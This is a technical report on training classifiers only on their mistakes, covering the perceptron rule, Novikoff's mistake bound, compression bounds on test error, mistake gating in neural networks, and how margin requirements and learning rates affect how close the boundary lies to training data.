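# Training neural networks only on their mistakes: the perceptron rule and its effect on generalisation, margins and robustness

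## What it means to update only on mistakes

Mistake-driven learning trains a classifier by changing its weights only when it gets an example wrong. The perceptron, one of the earliest learning machines, could train this way by 1960. Most neural networks now train by backpropagation, which in its usual form changes the weights on almost every example, including those the network already gets right. Some of that computation looks wasted, and several research groups have tried to avoid it. Proofs and experimental results do not fully agree on what is lost by skipping these updates.

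### Scores, boundaries and margins

A classifier takes an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, and returns a class. The input is a list of numbers, x, from which the classifier computes a score. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of the score is the predicted label. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, has one weight for each input number, and its score is the weighted sum w · x. A neural network passes the input through several layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step between layers.

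The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to the other. It is a straight line for a linear classifier with two input numbers, but it can bend for a network.

The word "margin" can refer to two quantities. The score margin is the label times the score, m = y(w · x), which is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. (With several classes, it is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.) The geometric margin is the distance from an example to the decision boundary, and for a whole training set it is the smallest such distance. In a linear classifier, the geometric margin of a correct example is its score margin divided by the length of w. For example, with weights (3, 4), whose length is 5, an input (1, 0.5) with label +1 has a score margin of 5 and a geometric margin of 1. Multiplying both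 weights by ten raises the score margin to 50 but does not move the boundary, so the geometric margin is still 1. A large score margin therefore does not prove that an example is far from the boundary.

Training error is the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples it did not train on. A classifier generalises well if its test error is low. Many boundaries can separate the same training data perfectly but classify new inputs differently, so a training rule matters partly because it determines which of these boundaries the classifier learns.

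It is hard to train a network by minimising its number of mistakes directly, because that number changes in jumps. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves it the same, so there is no way to tell which direction to move the weight. Programmers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother penalty used in place of the count. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent takes a step after a single example or a small batch, rather than after the whole training set. In a network with several layers, backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input.

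### The perceptron rule

The perceptron rule trains a linear classifier. When the classifier mislabels an example x with label y, the rule adds y times x to the weights; otherwise it leaves them unchanged. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) presents the algorithm in nine lines, only one of which changes the weights.

Each correction raises the score margin on the misclassified example by the squared length of its input x. Suppose the weights are (2, −1) and the input is (1, 3) with label +1. The score is −1, which is a mistake. The rule changes the weights to (3, 2), and the score on the same input becomes 9, far above zero. If earlier corrections had pushed the score much further below zero, the same example might have needed several corrections before it was classified correctly.

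A procedure for updating only on mistakes was in print by February 1960, when *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explained how to train the physical perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. Later writers usually credit the rule to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper, *The Perceptron*, which introduced the machine, but the training described there also changes the machine when it is right. The experimenter either forces the desired response on every trial or reinforces correct responses positively and wrong ones negatively.

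The Mark I stored its adjustable weights as the positions of 512 motor-driven potentiometers. For "error correction", the operator showed it a pattern, let it answer, and closed the feedback circuit only for the response units that had answered wrongly. The motors then turned until the operator saw that the answer had flipped. The less often the operator checked, the further the weights could run past that point, which the manual calls over-correction. Hay and colleagues wrote, without giving figures, that error correction generally led to better learning than "forced learning", in which the operator imposed the right response and the weights changed every time. Two years later, Rosenblatt (1962) defined the procedure formally in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, setting the size of the change to zero unless the current response is wrong.

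The perceptron rule is also a case of stochastic gradient descent, so it can be compared directly with modern training. The loss is max(0, −m), known as the perceptron loss. When m is positive, the loss is flat at zero and the weights don't change. When m is negative, the loss equals −y(w · x), and a gradient descent step of size one adds y times x to the weights. Bottou (2012), in a guide to stochastic gradient descent, lists the perceptron among the classic algorithms that can be derived this way in their original form. At m = 0 the loss has a corner, so its slope there is a matter of convention, and Bottou treats this case as a mistake. This choice matters when the weights start at zero, because every score is then zero and a rule that accepted a zero score as correct would never begin to learn.

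For a perceptron that starts from zero weights, the learning rate changes only the scale of the weights. A learning rate of 0.01 yields the same mistakes on the same examples as a learning rate of 1, with weights a hundred times smaller. In networks with several layers, however, the learning rate matters a good deal for mistake-driven training.

### How far one example moves the weights

If a linear model's loss depends only on the score margin m, each step of stochastic gradient descent on an example x with label y adds the learning rate times g times y times x to the weights. Here g is the rate at which the loss falls as m increases, measured at the current m, and it is the only part of this formula that depends on the choice of loss. A positive g increases the example's margin, and a negative g reduces it.

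The perceptron's loss can be compared with three others. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), reaches zero only when the score margin reaches 1. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification networks; its g is 1/(1 + e^m). Squared error, ½(y − score)², measures how far the score is from a target of +1 or −1, and its g is 1 − m. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff used squared error in 1960 for a linear machine called Adaline, so a rule that also learns from correct answers dates from the same year as the Mark I manual. The table gives g for an example that is narrowly wrong, one that is narrowly right and one that is right by a wide margin. It also includes forced learning, in which g is always 1.

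| Rule or loss | Narrowly wrong (m = −0.1) | Narrowly right (m = 0.1) | Right by a lot (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.047 |
| Squared error | 1.1 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Forced learning | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hinge loss and the perceptron loss give different updates only for examples that are classified correctly with a score margin below 1. The support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide geometric margin, combines the hinge loss with a penalty on the size of the weights. It needs the penalty because scaling up the weights increases the score margin of every correctly classified example, so requiring a score margin of 1 means little unless the weights are kept small. In the update Bottou gives for the support vector machine, the penalty shrinks the weights slightly even when an example is classified correctly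 by a comfortable margin.

The logistic loss has no cut-off, so an example contributes to the gradient however large its margin m. At m = 3 it contributes about a tenth as much as it would at the boundary, and at m = 10 less than one ten-thousandth as much. If most examples in a large training set are correctly classified, their contributions can still add up to a considerable total.

The −2 in the squared-error row is correct. The target for a positive example is a score of exactly 1, and a score of 3 exceeds it by 2, so gradient descent lowers the score. Squared error penalises scores above the target as well as scores below it. With several hundred examples far out on the correct side, these updates can shift the boundary noticeably, and not always in a helpful direction. The effect of updating on correct examples therefore depends on the loss. Logistic loss always pushes them further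 from the boundary, while squared error does so only until the score margin reaches 1 and then pulls them back towards it.

### Switching the gradient off

Nothing about the perceptron's idea requires a linear model. Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Lazy learning*, applied it to networks that train by backpropagation, and observed that the change takes a single line of code. In outline, with the added line marked:

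```
for x, label in training_data:
    scores = network(x)
    if argmax(scores) == label: continue   # the added line
    loss(scores, label).backward()
    update_weights()
```

They called this pure lazy learning. Pache and van Rossum (2026) later renamed it pure mistake gating in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, and this report uses that term from here on. Their interest is partly biological, because changing synapses seems to take a significant amount of an animal's energy. Flies that went through aversive conditioning and were then starved died 20% sooner than control flies. On a computer, the method saves computation by skipping the backward pass and the weight change whenever the network's answer is right, though the computer must still calculate the network's scores to check the answer.

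Ordinary training updates the network on almost every example, because the surrogate loss is almost never exactly zero. Suppose a digit classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.4 and its nearest rival 0.35, so its answer is right. Cross-entropy still pushes up the correct digit's score with a strength of 0.6, which is 1 minus its probability. Gating, which allows updates only on mistakes, reduces that push to zero.

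Without gating, the logistic loss produces gradients of similar size for a narrowly wrong example (0.525) and a narrowly right one (0.475). Gating keeps the first and sets the second to 0, so the gradient changes abruptly where the answer becomes correct. Under squared error, gating removes both the outward push of 0.9 and the inward pull of 2 on correct examples. In a linear model, gated logistic training is therefore close to the perceptron rule. Each mistake moves the weights by between half and all of a perceptron step, and correct answers don't move them.

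With two classes, pure mistake gating is gradient descent on max(0, L(m) − L(0)), where L(m) is the logistic loss at margin m. This clipped loss falls to zero at the decision boundary and stays at zero beyond it. With ten classes, the cross-entropy of an example on the boundary can be anywhere from ln 2 (about 0.69) to ln 10 (about 2.3), depending on how the network spreads its probability over the other classes. Subtracting a single constant therefore can't bring the loss to zero everywhere on the boundary, and the gated rule is no longer gradient descent on any continuous clipped loss of this kind.

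Gating also changes when training ends. Once a network reaches zero training error, pure mistake gating finds nothing left to correct, and the weights stay fixed however long the program runs. Ordinary training on the logistic loss carries on, because every example still contributes a little. (A variant, memorised mistake gating, also keeps updating on any example that the network got wrong at some earlier point.)

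Results proved for the perceptron do not automatically apply to the gated network. The most important of these limits how many mistakes the perceptron can make when some linear classifier separates the data. In a linear model, the update for a given mistake is always y times x, whatever the current weights are. In a network, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights replaces x, and this gradient depends on the weights themselves. Mistakes on the same image can therefore change a hidden layer's weights in one direction early in training and in another direction later. If every unit in a hidden layer outputs zero for an image, as the common rectified units do whenever their input is negative, a mistake on that image leaves the weights into that layer unchanged.

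Rosenblatt's machine also had an intermediate layer, but in what he called a simple perceptron, the connections into that layer never change. Only the last set of connections learns, so the part that learns is a linear classifier with fixed inputs. Backpropagation, by contrast, changes the inputs to the last layer while that layer is learning.

In Pache and van Rossum's view, updates on correct examples steer the network away from its decision boundaries. When gating removes these updates, they argue, the boundary ends up close to the training examples, and a slight change to an input can flip the answer. They call this kind of generalisation fragile. Their account fits the logistic loss well, but it fits squared error, which they used for their 2023 digit experiments, only for examples that have not yet reached their target. It also doesn't establish how much a boundary's closeness to the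 training data affects performance on new data.

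## Proofs that learning from mistakes can generalise

A linear classifier trained only on the examples it gets wrong can provably do well on new inputs if the data is separable, meaning that some linear classifier labels all of it correctly. The proof limits how many mistakes the perceptron can make, then shows that a classifier built from few mistakes is unlikely to have a high test error. The same argument gives weaker guarantees for gated logistic regression and a simple kind of two-layer network.

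### Novikoff's theorem

Suppose every training input has length at most R. Let u be the weights, scaled to length 1, of the linear classifier that separates the data with the largest geometric margin, and let γ be that margin. Then y(u · x) is at least γ for every training example. The perceptron never uses u, which appears only in the proof.

The perceptron starts from zero weights and makes k mistakes. Each mistake adds y times x to the weights w, so u · w rises by y(u · x), which is at least γ. After k mistakes,

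u · w ≥ kγ.

The weights also get longer, but only slowly. A mistake changes their squared length to

|w + yx|² = |w|² + 2y(w · x) + |x|².

The perceptron got this example wrong, so the middle term is zero or negative, and the squared length grows by at most R². After k mistakes |w| is therefore at most R√k. Since u has length 1, u · w can't exceed |w|, and so

kγ ≤ u · w ≤ |w| ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

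With R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of examples, their order or the number of passes. However, the margin γ is the smallest distance from any example in the data set to the separating boundary, so adding examples can shrink it and raise the limit.

On some data sets, the number of mistakes reaches the limit exactly. Suppose there are 100 inputs, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, all labelled +1. The best u has every weight equal to 0.1, so γ is 0.1 and the limit is 100. Each input has a score of zero when the perceptron first processes it, which counts as a mistake, so the perceptron makes 100 mistakes in total.

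The weights lengthen slowly because the rule skips correct examples. On a correct example the middle term is positive, so a rule that added y times x on every example could lengthen the weights much faster, and the proof would fail.

Albert Novikoff presented this argument at a symposium in April 1962. Several people had already proved that the perceptron stops making mistakes on separable data, and Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, called this one of the most often re-proved results in the field. Novikoff's report states only that the number of corrections is finite, but the explicit limit follows from its two inequalities. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Large Margin Classification Using the Perceptron Algorithm*, credit the limit to both Novikoff and H. D. Block.

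### The same argument for gated logistic regression

A gated logistic update adds ηg times y times x to the weights, where η is the learning rate and g, which is 1/(1 + e^m), lies between 1/2 and 1 on a mistake. Let S be the sum of g over all k mistakes, and start from zero weights as before. Progress along u is now

u · w ≥ ηγS.

For the length, each mistake adds at most η²g²R² to |w|². Because g is at most 1, g² is at most g, and so

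|w|² ≤ η²R²S.

Combining the two gives ηγS ≤ ηR√S, or S ≤ (R/γ)². Every mistake contributes at least 1/2 to S, so k is at most 2S, and

k ≤ 2(R/γ)².

The learning rate η cancels, so the limit is the same for any fixed η. In the running example, the limit rises from 100 mistakes to 200.

Squared error needs a little more care, because its g is 1 − m, which has no ceiling when an example is badly wrong. Write a for the size of the negative score, so that m = −a and g = 1 + a. The squared length then changes by at most

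−2ηa(1 + a) + η²R²(1 + a)².

If η is no larger than 1/R², this expression is greatest at a = 0, where it equals η²R². Each mistake still moves the weights at least ηγ along u, so k is again at most (R/γ)². Gated squared error therefore has the same limit on mistakes as the perceptron in a linear model with a small enough learning rate.

Ordinary logistic regression, with no gate, behaves like a perceptron when the learning rate is very large. Big steps produce big weights, which lead to large positive or negative score margins. The factor g is then close to 1 for wrong answers and close to 0 for right ones. Tyurin (2024) proved in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm* that as the learning rate grows, gradient descent over the whole training set turns into a batch perceptron, which averages the corrections for all current mistakes. On two-class subsets of four image collections,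 with 5,000 images each, runs with the largest steps matched the batch perceptron almost exactly. These runs also reached perfect training accuracy sooner than runs with small steps, even though their logistic loss was higher along the way.

The batch version has a worse limit of n(R/γ)² steps for n examples. A lone mistake in a batch of n moves the weights by only 1/n of a normal correction, and Tyurin constructed data on which the number of steps does grow in proportion to n. In a related example, *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026) describes sets of three inputs, all with length below 1 and with a margin of at least 0.138, on which a perceptron started from zero finishes after one iteration. These sets illustrate why the learning rate required by the paper's theorem has to depend on another property of the data, called the gap. How closely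 ungated training resembles mistake-driven training therefore depends on both the step size and the data.

### From few mistakes to low test error

The perceptron's final weights are a sum of the training examples it got wrong, each multiplied by its label and by the number of times the perceptron misclassified it. Suppose d of the n training examples appear in this sum. Retraining on only those d examples, in the same order, would give the same weights, because the other n − d never changed them. The final classifier gets all the omitted examples right, so they serve as a kind of test set.

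They are not quite a fair test set, since training itself determined which examples to leave out. In 2000, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson, in *From Margin To Sparsity*, corrected for this with a compression argument that goes back to Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Imagine fixing the positions of the d examples before drawing any data. If the resulting classifier has a true error above ε, the chance that it gets all n − d other examples right is at most (1 − ε)^(n−d), which is no more than e^(−ε(n−d)). To allow for the choice, the proof adds up this probability over every way of picking d examples from n. There are C(n, d) of these. It also allows for the n possible values of d. Setting the total to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

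test error ≤ [ln C(n, d) + ln n + ln(1/δ)] / (n − d).

Here "test error" means the error rate over the whole distribution the data come from, not on one finite sample. Novikoff's theorem limits the number of mistakes, and therefore d, because the sum can't contain more distinct examples than there were mistakes. With 60,000 examples, at most 100 mistakes and δ = 0.05, the test error is below 1.3%. For gated logistic regression, with up to 200 mistakes, the limit is 2.3%. With 1,000 examples and 100 mistakes, the limit is 37%, which is a weak guarantee.

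Graepel and colleagues applied the formula to Freund and Schapire's results on 60,000 handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, one classifier was trained to distinguish it from the other nine. Each classifier was linear in products of up to four pixel values. The table compares the perceptron with the support vector machine (SVM), which maximises the margin. "Examples used" is d, and the limits use δ = 0.05.

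| Digit | Perceptron error | SVM error | Examples used, perceptron | Examples used, SVM | Limit, perceptron | Limit, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 740 | 1,379 | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 643 | 989 | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1,168 | 1,958 | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1,512 | 1,900 | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1,078 | 1,224 | 9.2% | 10.2% |
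| 5 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1,277 | 2,024 | 10.5% | 15.3% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 823 | 1,527 | 7.4% | 12.2% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1,103 | 2,064 | 9.4% | 15.5% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1,856 | 2,332 | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 9 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1,920 | 2,765 | 14.6% | 19.6% |

For digit 0, ln C(60,000, 740) is about 3,984, the other two terms add 14, and dividing by 59,260 gives an upper limit of 6.7% on the error rate. The perceptron used fewer examples than the SVM for every digit, so its limit is always lower. But the SVM had the lower measured error on five digits, the perceptron on one, and they tied on four. Where they differed, it was by a tenth of a percentage point. The perceptron's limits are 18 to 34 times its measured error rates. Limits this loose can show that learning from mistakes works, but not which of two working methods is better.

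Graepel and colleagues stress that the perceptron doesn't have to find a classifier with a large margin, as long as one exists. Researchers had argued that an SVM generalises because of the margin it attains, and the best limits on error then available depended on that margin. One such limit would have needed more than 410 million examples to guarantee an error of 11.2% on digit 0. The perceptron's guarantee depends instead on γ, the largest margin achievable on the data, because γ limits how many mistakes the perceptron can make in training.

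A wide margin also does not ensure that a classifier depends on few examples. Suppose the two classes lie on parallel lines a distance √2 apart, inside a circle of radius R = 1. Every training point is equally close to the widest-margin boundary, so the SVM may use all of them. The widest margin γ is √2/2, so (R/γ)² = 2 and the perceptron uses at most two points.

None of this guarantees the perceptron a minimum margin. Training stops as soon as every training example is classified correctly, and the boundary may then lie very close to some of them. The proof limits the classifier's error rate on new inputs from the same source as the training data, but not on inputs that someone has deliberately shifted slightly. The boundary can therefore be fragile to changed inputs, as Pache and van Rossum suggest, even when the test error is low.

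### The voted perceptron

Freund and Schapire's voted perceptron trains by the perceptron rule but keeps every set of weights it passes through, not just the last. All the sets vote on each new input, and each set gets one vote for every training example it classified correctly before making a mistake. Correctly classified examples therefore affect the final answer without changing any weights or requiring backpropagation.

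The guarantee comes from a short argument about random order. Draw n + 1 examples at random and run the perceptron through them once. It makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, so the chance of a mistake at a randomly chosen position is at most (R/γ)²/(n + 1). Whatever example sits at that position is new to the perceptron when it gets there, so this is also the chance of an error on a new input. Voting can at most double it, because a wrong majority means that at least half of the votes were wrong. For separable data, the chance that the voted perceptron misclassifies a new input is therefore at most

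2(R/γ)²/(n + 1),

with (R/γ)² averaged over random draws of the data. With 60,000 examples and γ = 0.1, this is 0.33%, well below the 1.3% from the compression formula. The two guarantees are of different kinds, however. The compression limit holds for at least 95% of training sets, while this one is an average over them. Freund and Schapire also quote a 1974 theorem by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis for the perceptron's final weights after it stops making mistakes. It has no factor of two, so the running example gets 0.17% with no voting at all.

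In the digit experiments, voting helped most when training was short. With enough training, all the perceptron variants reached roughly the same accuracy, close to but below that of the widest-margin classifier. Accuracy kept improving after the first pass through the data, which Freund and Schapire could not explain theoretically.

Real data are often not separable, and a perceptron that goes through such data repeatedly never stops making mistakes. Freund and Schapire showed that the number of mistakes in a single pass is still bounded. For any unit vector u and target margin γ > 0, an example's shortfall is the amount by which y(u · x) falls below γ, or zero if it doesn't. If D is the square root of the sum of squared shortfalls, the perceptron makes at most ((R + D)/γ)² mistakes. They proved this by giving every example one extra input of its own, which makes the data separable without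 changing any of the perceptron's predictions, and then applying Novikoff's theorem.

One bad example can raise this limit a lot. Take R = 1 and γ = 0.1, and suppose a single example lies 0.5 on the wrong side of the boundary. Its shortfall is 0.6, which raises the limit from 100 mistakes to 256. Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove a different limit, which divides each shortfall by γ and adds up the results without squaring them. The one shortfall here becomes 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the limit is (10 + √6)², or about 155 mistakes.

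The compression argument also has a version for classifiers that still make some training errors. Graepel, Herbrich and Shawe-Taylor, in *Generalisation Error Bounds for Sparse Linear Classifiers*, give a limit equal to the error rate on the unused examples plus a term that shrinks only with the square root of their number. For 100 used examples out of 60,000, that extra term alone is about 8%. (Wrong labels are a common reason for data not to be separable, and they raise problems of their own for mistake-driven training.)

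### Networks with a hidden layer

In a network, the direction of an update depends on the current weights, so Novikoff's proof does not work in general. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues, 2017) gives a version that works in one setting. The network has one hidden layer of H units, and training changes only the weights into that layer. The output weights are fixed at 1/√H for half the units and −1/√H for the other half. Each unit is a leaky rectified unit, which passes positive values through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by α, a number between 0 and 1. The inputs have length at most 1, and some linear classifier separates them with margin γ. Such data don't require a hidden layer, but Brutzkus and colleagues wanted to know whether a large network would overfit them.

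Training uses the hinge loss on one example at a time, so it updates the weights on examples classified correctly by a small margin as well as on mistakes.

The proof compares the hidden weights W with a set of weights U that has u for every positive-output unit and −u for every negative-output one. The length of U is √H. Each unit responds to its input with a slope of at least α, so every update raises U · W by at least √H ηαγ. Its score margin is below 1, so |W|² grows by at most 2η + η². Starting from hidden weights of zero, which keeps the algebra short, k updates give

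√H ηαγk ≤ U · W ≤ √H |W| ≤ √H √(k(2η + η²)).

The √H cancels, leaving

k ≤ (1 + 2/η)/(αγ)².

Brutzkus and colleagues allow a random start, which adds further terms, but the limit still doesn't depend on the number of hidden units.

Under pure mistake gating, the network updates only when its score is on the wrong side, so the 2η term disappears. With hinge-sized updates, k is then at most 1/(αγ)² for any learning rate. Gated logistic updates double this to 2/(αγ)², by the same steps as in the linear case. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the limits are 400 and 800 mistakes, compared with 1,200 updates for the full hinge loss at a learning rate of 1. The limits rise steeply as α falls, and at α = 0.01, a common setting, the limit for gated hinge-sized updates is a million.

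A compression argument then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error after k updates on n training examples is at most (8k/n) ln(n/δ). This limit too is independent of width, which is surprising because a wide enough network has other settings that fit the training data perfectly but do badly on new data. However, the limit is very weak. With 1,200 updates, it exceeds 100% for 60,000 examples and falls to 10% only at about 1.7 million. Brutzkus and colleagues also trained networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using 3,000 images that a linear classifier could separate. All three networks fitted the training images and generalised well to 1,000 others.

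With ordinary rectified units, α is zero and the proof fails because an update may make no progress. Training can fail too. Brutzkus and colleagues analysed inputs that each have a single 1 in a different position, all with the same label. If every positive-output unit starts out inactive on one of these inputs, the network never learns it. For 784 such inputs, their theorem gives at least a 95% chance that training gets stuck with 16 hidden units and at least a 95% chance that it succeeds with 30. Extra width helps because each input is then more likely to activate at least one of these units.

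A later result does say something about the margin that training reaches. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*, studied the same kind of leaky network, trained by gradient descent on the whole data set at once. They proved that training stops after finitely many steps, with every score margin at least 1 and with weights no longer than a constant times those of the widest-margin linear classifier. Short weights mean that the score can't change quickly as the input moves, so every training example ends up at least a fixed fraction of αγ from the boundary. The proof relies on the hinge loss's required score margin, so it doesn't apply to pure mistake gating. (The perceptron has a variant with a required margin, which brings back a guarantee of this kind.)

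All of these limits on mistakes require some gap between the classes. Suppose the classes meet at an unknown point on a line, and an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary can keep picking a point between the nearest known examples of the two classes and declaring the learner's answer wrong, so the number of mistakes has no limit. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) gives a similar result for two-layer networks with ordinary or leaky rectified units. No learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes when it must predict the exact output of an unknown network of this kind on inputs chosen by an adversary. This holds whether or not the learner also updates on the examples it gets right.

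## How close to the data the boundary stops

A perceptron can stop learning with its boundary almost touching a training example, even when the data allow a much wider margin, because the rule corrects the weights only when an example is misclassified.

### A boundary that almost touches an example

Suppose a perceptron starts from zero weights and trains on two examples, A = (1, 0) with label +1 and B = (−0.01, −0.99) with label −1. A scores zero, which counts as a mistake, so the weights become (1, 0). B then scores −0.01, which has the right sign, so training ends after a single update. The boundary is the vertical line through the origin, 0.01 away from B. Moving B to the right by slightly more than that changes its predicted label.

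Weights of (1, 1) would give a much larger margin. A would score 1 and B would score −1, and dividing the size of each score by the length of the weights, √2, gives a distance of 0.707 from the boundary for both examples. This is the largest margin possible for a line through the origin, and the perceptron ends with about a seventieth of it. Reversing the order doesn't help, because if B comes first, the weights become (0.01, 0.99) and A lies 0.01 from the boundary.

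Any small ε can replace 0.01. Placing B at (−ε, −(1 − ε)) keeps the best margin at 0.707 and leaves the perceptron with a margin of ε. The perceptron therefore can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best margin. Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins*, make the same point about perceptrons with several classes.

The boundary can even pass through a training example. *The Perceptron Learning Algorithm*, a chapter of an online university course, trains perceptrons on four logic gates and counts a score of zero as class 1. For the AND gate, the final score is 2x₁ + x₂ − 3, which is zero at (1, 1), the only input that should give 1. The other three gates also end with a training example on the boundary. The line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 would also separate the AND classes, and it is 0.35 from the nearest inputs.

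The limits on test error from the mistake bound still apply to such classifiers, whatever margin they attain.

### Requiring a margin

The usual fix, which dates from the 1960s, is to also update on correctly classified examples whose score margin is too small. The margin perceptron adds ηyx to the weights whenever y(w · x) is at most 1, where η is the learning rate. This is stochastic gradient descent on the hinge loss, without the support vector machine's penalty on large weights. Collobert and Bengio (2004), in *Links between Perceptrons, MLPs and SVMs*, worked out how much of the largest possible margin this method achieves.

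Their proof extends Novikoff's by one step. As before, every input has length at most R, u is the unit-length classifier with the best margin γ, and the weights start at zero. Each update raises u · w by at least ηγ. Updates happen only when y(w · x) is at most 1, so each one adds at most 2η + η²R² to the squared length of w. After k updates,

ηγk ≤ u · w ≤ |w| ≤ √(k(2η + η²R²)),

and therefore

k ≤ (2/η + R²)/γ².

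So training stops. Putting this limit on k back into the bound on |w| gives

|w| ≤ (2 + ηR²)/γ.

Once training has stopped, every score margin is above 1, so every example is more than 1/|w| from the boundary. Hence

final margin ≥ γ/(2 + ηR²).

The original perceptron fails at the last step, because its final score margins have no lower limit except zero.

With R = 1, the guaranteed margin is just under half the best margin at a learning rate of 0.01, a third at a rate of 1 and a twelfth at a rate of 10. (Collobert and Bengio measure the full width of the gap between the classes, which is twice the distance used here, but the fractions are the same.) The result is for classifiers without a bias, which is a learned constant added to the score. Learning a bias weakens the guarantee by a further factor of at least √(1 + R²), or about 1.4 when R = 1.

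On A and B, a margin perceptron with a learning rate of 1 makes three updates and ends with weights (1.02, 1.98). Its margin is 0.458, or 65% of the best possible margin. With a learning rate of 0.01, it makes 201 updates and reaches a margin of 0.704, which is over 99% of the best possible.

The proof guarantees no more than half the best possible margin, however small the learning rate. This is partly because the bound is loose: the proof treats every update as if the score margin were already 1, though early updates happen near zero. But even tiny steps don't always lead to the best margin. Suppose there are two examples with label +1, a short one at (0.5, 0) and a long one at (0.6, 0.8). The best weights point along (1, 0) and give a margin of 0.5. A margin perceptron that alternates between the examples in tiny steps corrects both at first. When the long one passes the threshold, the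 weights are about (0.85, 0.62), and further corrections to the short one raise only the first weight. Training ends near (2, 0.62) with a margin of 0.478, because the early corrections to the long example, which turned out to be unnecessary, permanently tilted the boundary.

An older rule avoids this by always updating on the example with the lowest score margin, stopping once every margin exceeds a threshold c. Krauth and Mézard (1987) designed it, in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, for networks that store patterns and recall them from damaged copies. In the case above, the rule corrects the short example almost every time, and the boundary ends up in the best position.

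Krauth and Mézard fixed the step size and varied the threshold, but only the ratio between the two matters. With R = 1, a threshold of c and steps of size 1 give the same boundaries as a threshold of 1 and a learning rate of 1/c. Their guarantee for rules of this type, the best margin divided by 2 + 1/c, is therefore the same as the one Collobert and Bengio derived 17 years later. For the worst-first rule, they proved the stronger result that the margin approaches the best one as c grows.

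The weights have a part along the best direction, u, and a sideways part at right angles to it. If the sideways part gave every example nearest to the best boundary a positive score margin, tilting u slightly that way would improve the best margin, which is impossible. The worst-classified example therefore never has a positive score margin under the sideways part, so correcting it adds at most R² to that part's squared length. After k steps of size 1, the sideways part is at most R√k long and the part along u is at least γk long. The ratio of the first to the second is at most R/(γ√k), which shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the weights turn towards u.

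This precision takes a lot of computation. The rule must check every example before each update, and the limit on the number of updates grows in proportion to c. Krauth and Mézard proved that the relative shortfall in the margin shrinks at least as fast as 1/√c, and in their simulations it shrank more like 1/c.

A large margin lets a network tolerate wrong inputs, but the boundary with the most room for small shifts in every direction need not tolerate the most flipped bits. In networks of 80 units storing 40 random patterns, the worst-first rule with c = 10 typically guaranteed correct recall in one step with up to 1.7 wrong bits. A different method, which limited the largest weight instead of the overall length of the weights, typically guaranteed it with up to 3.3. Limiting the largest weight suits flipped bits better because one wrong bit can change the score by at most twice that weight.

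Keeping the boundary far from every training example is not always desirable. Collobert and Bengio drew two clouds of points and placed a few stray members of one class close to the other. After a single pass, the margin perceptron's boundary was robust to the strays, and they recommend stopping there. Fewer updates keep the weight vector shorter, which widens the band around the boundary where score margins are below 1, and some training examples can lie inside that band.

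### Three effects of the learning rate

The learning rate's effect on the margin depends on the rule and the starting weights. For a perceptron started at zero, the learning rate changes only the scale of the weights, so the margin stays the same. The margin perceptron keeps its threshold at 1 whatever the step size, so smaller steps give a larger guaranteed margin. If a perceptron or a gated classifier starts from nonzero weights, very small steps leave the boundary almost touching an example.

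The table gives the final margin on A and B for each case, with A presented first. In the last column, training starts from weights (1, −0.5), which classify A correctly and B wrongly. The best possible margin is 0.707.

| Learning rate | Perceptron from zero | Margin perceptron from zero | Guarantee for margin perceptron | Perceptron from (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.707 | 0.353 | 0.0002 |
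| 1 | 0.010 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.441 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.700 | 0.059 | 0.116 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.015 |

In the last column, the perceptron with a learning rate of 0.001 makes 495 small corrections on B and stops as soon as B is on the correct side of the boundary. At a rate of 1, a single correction moves the boundary well past B. This leaves a gap between B and the boundary, but the gap doesn't keep growing as the rate increases. At a rate of 200, one correction is so large that the starting weights barely matter, and the result is close to what the perceptron would reach if it started from zero weights and saw B first.

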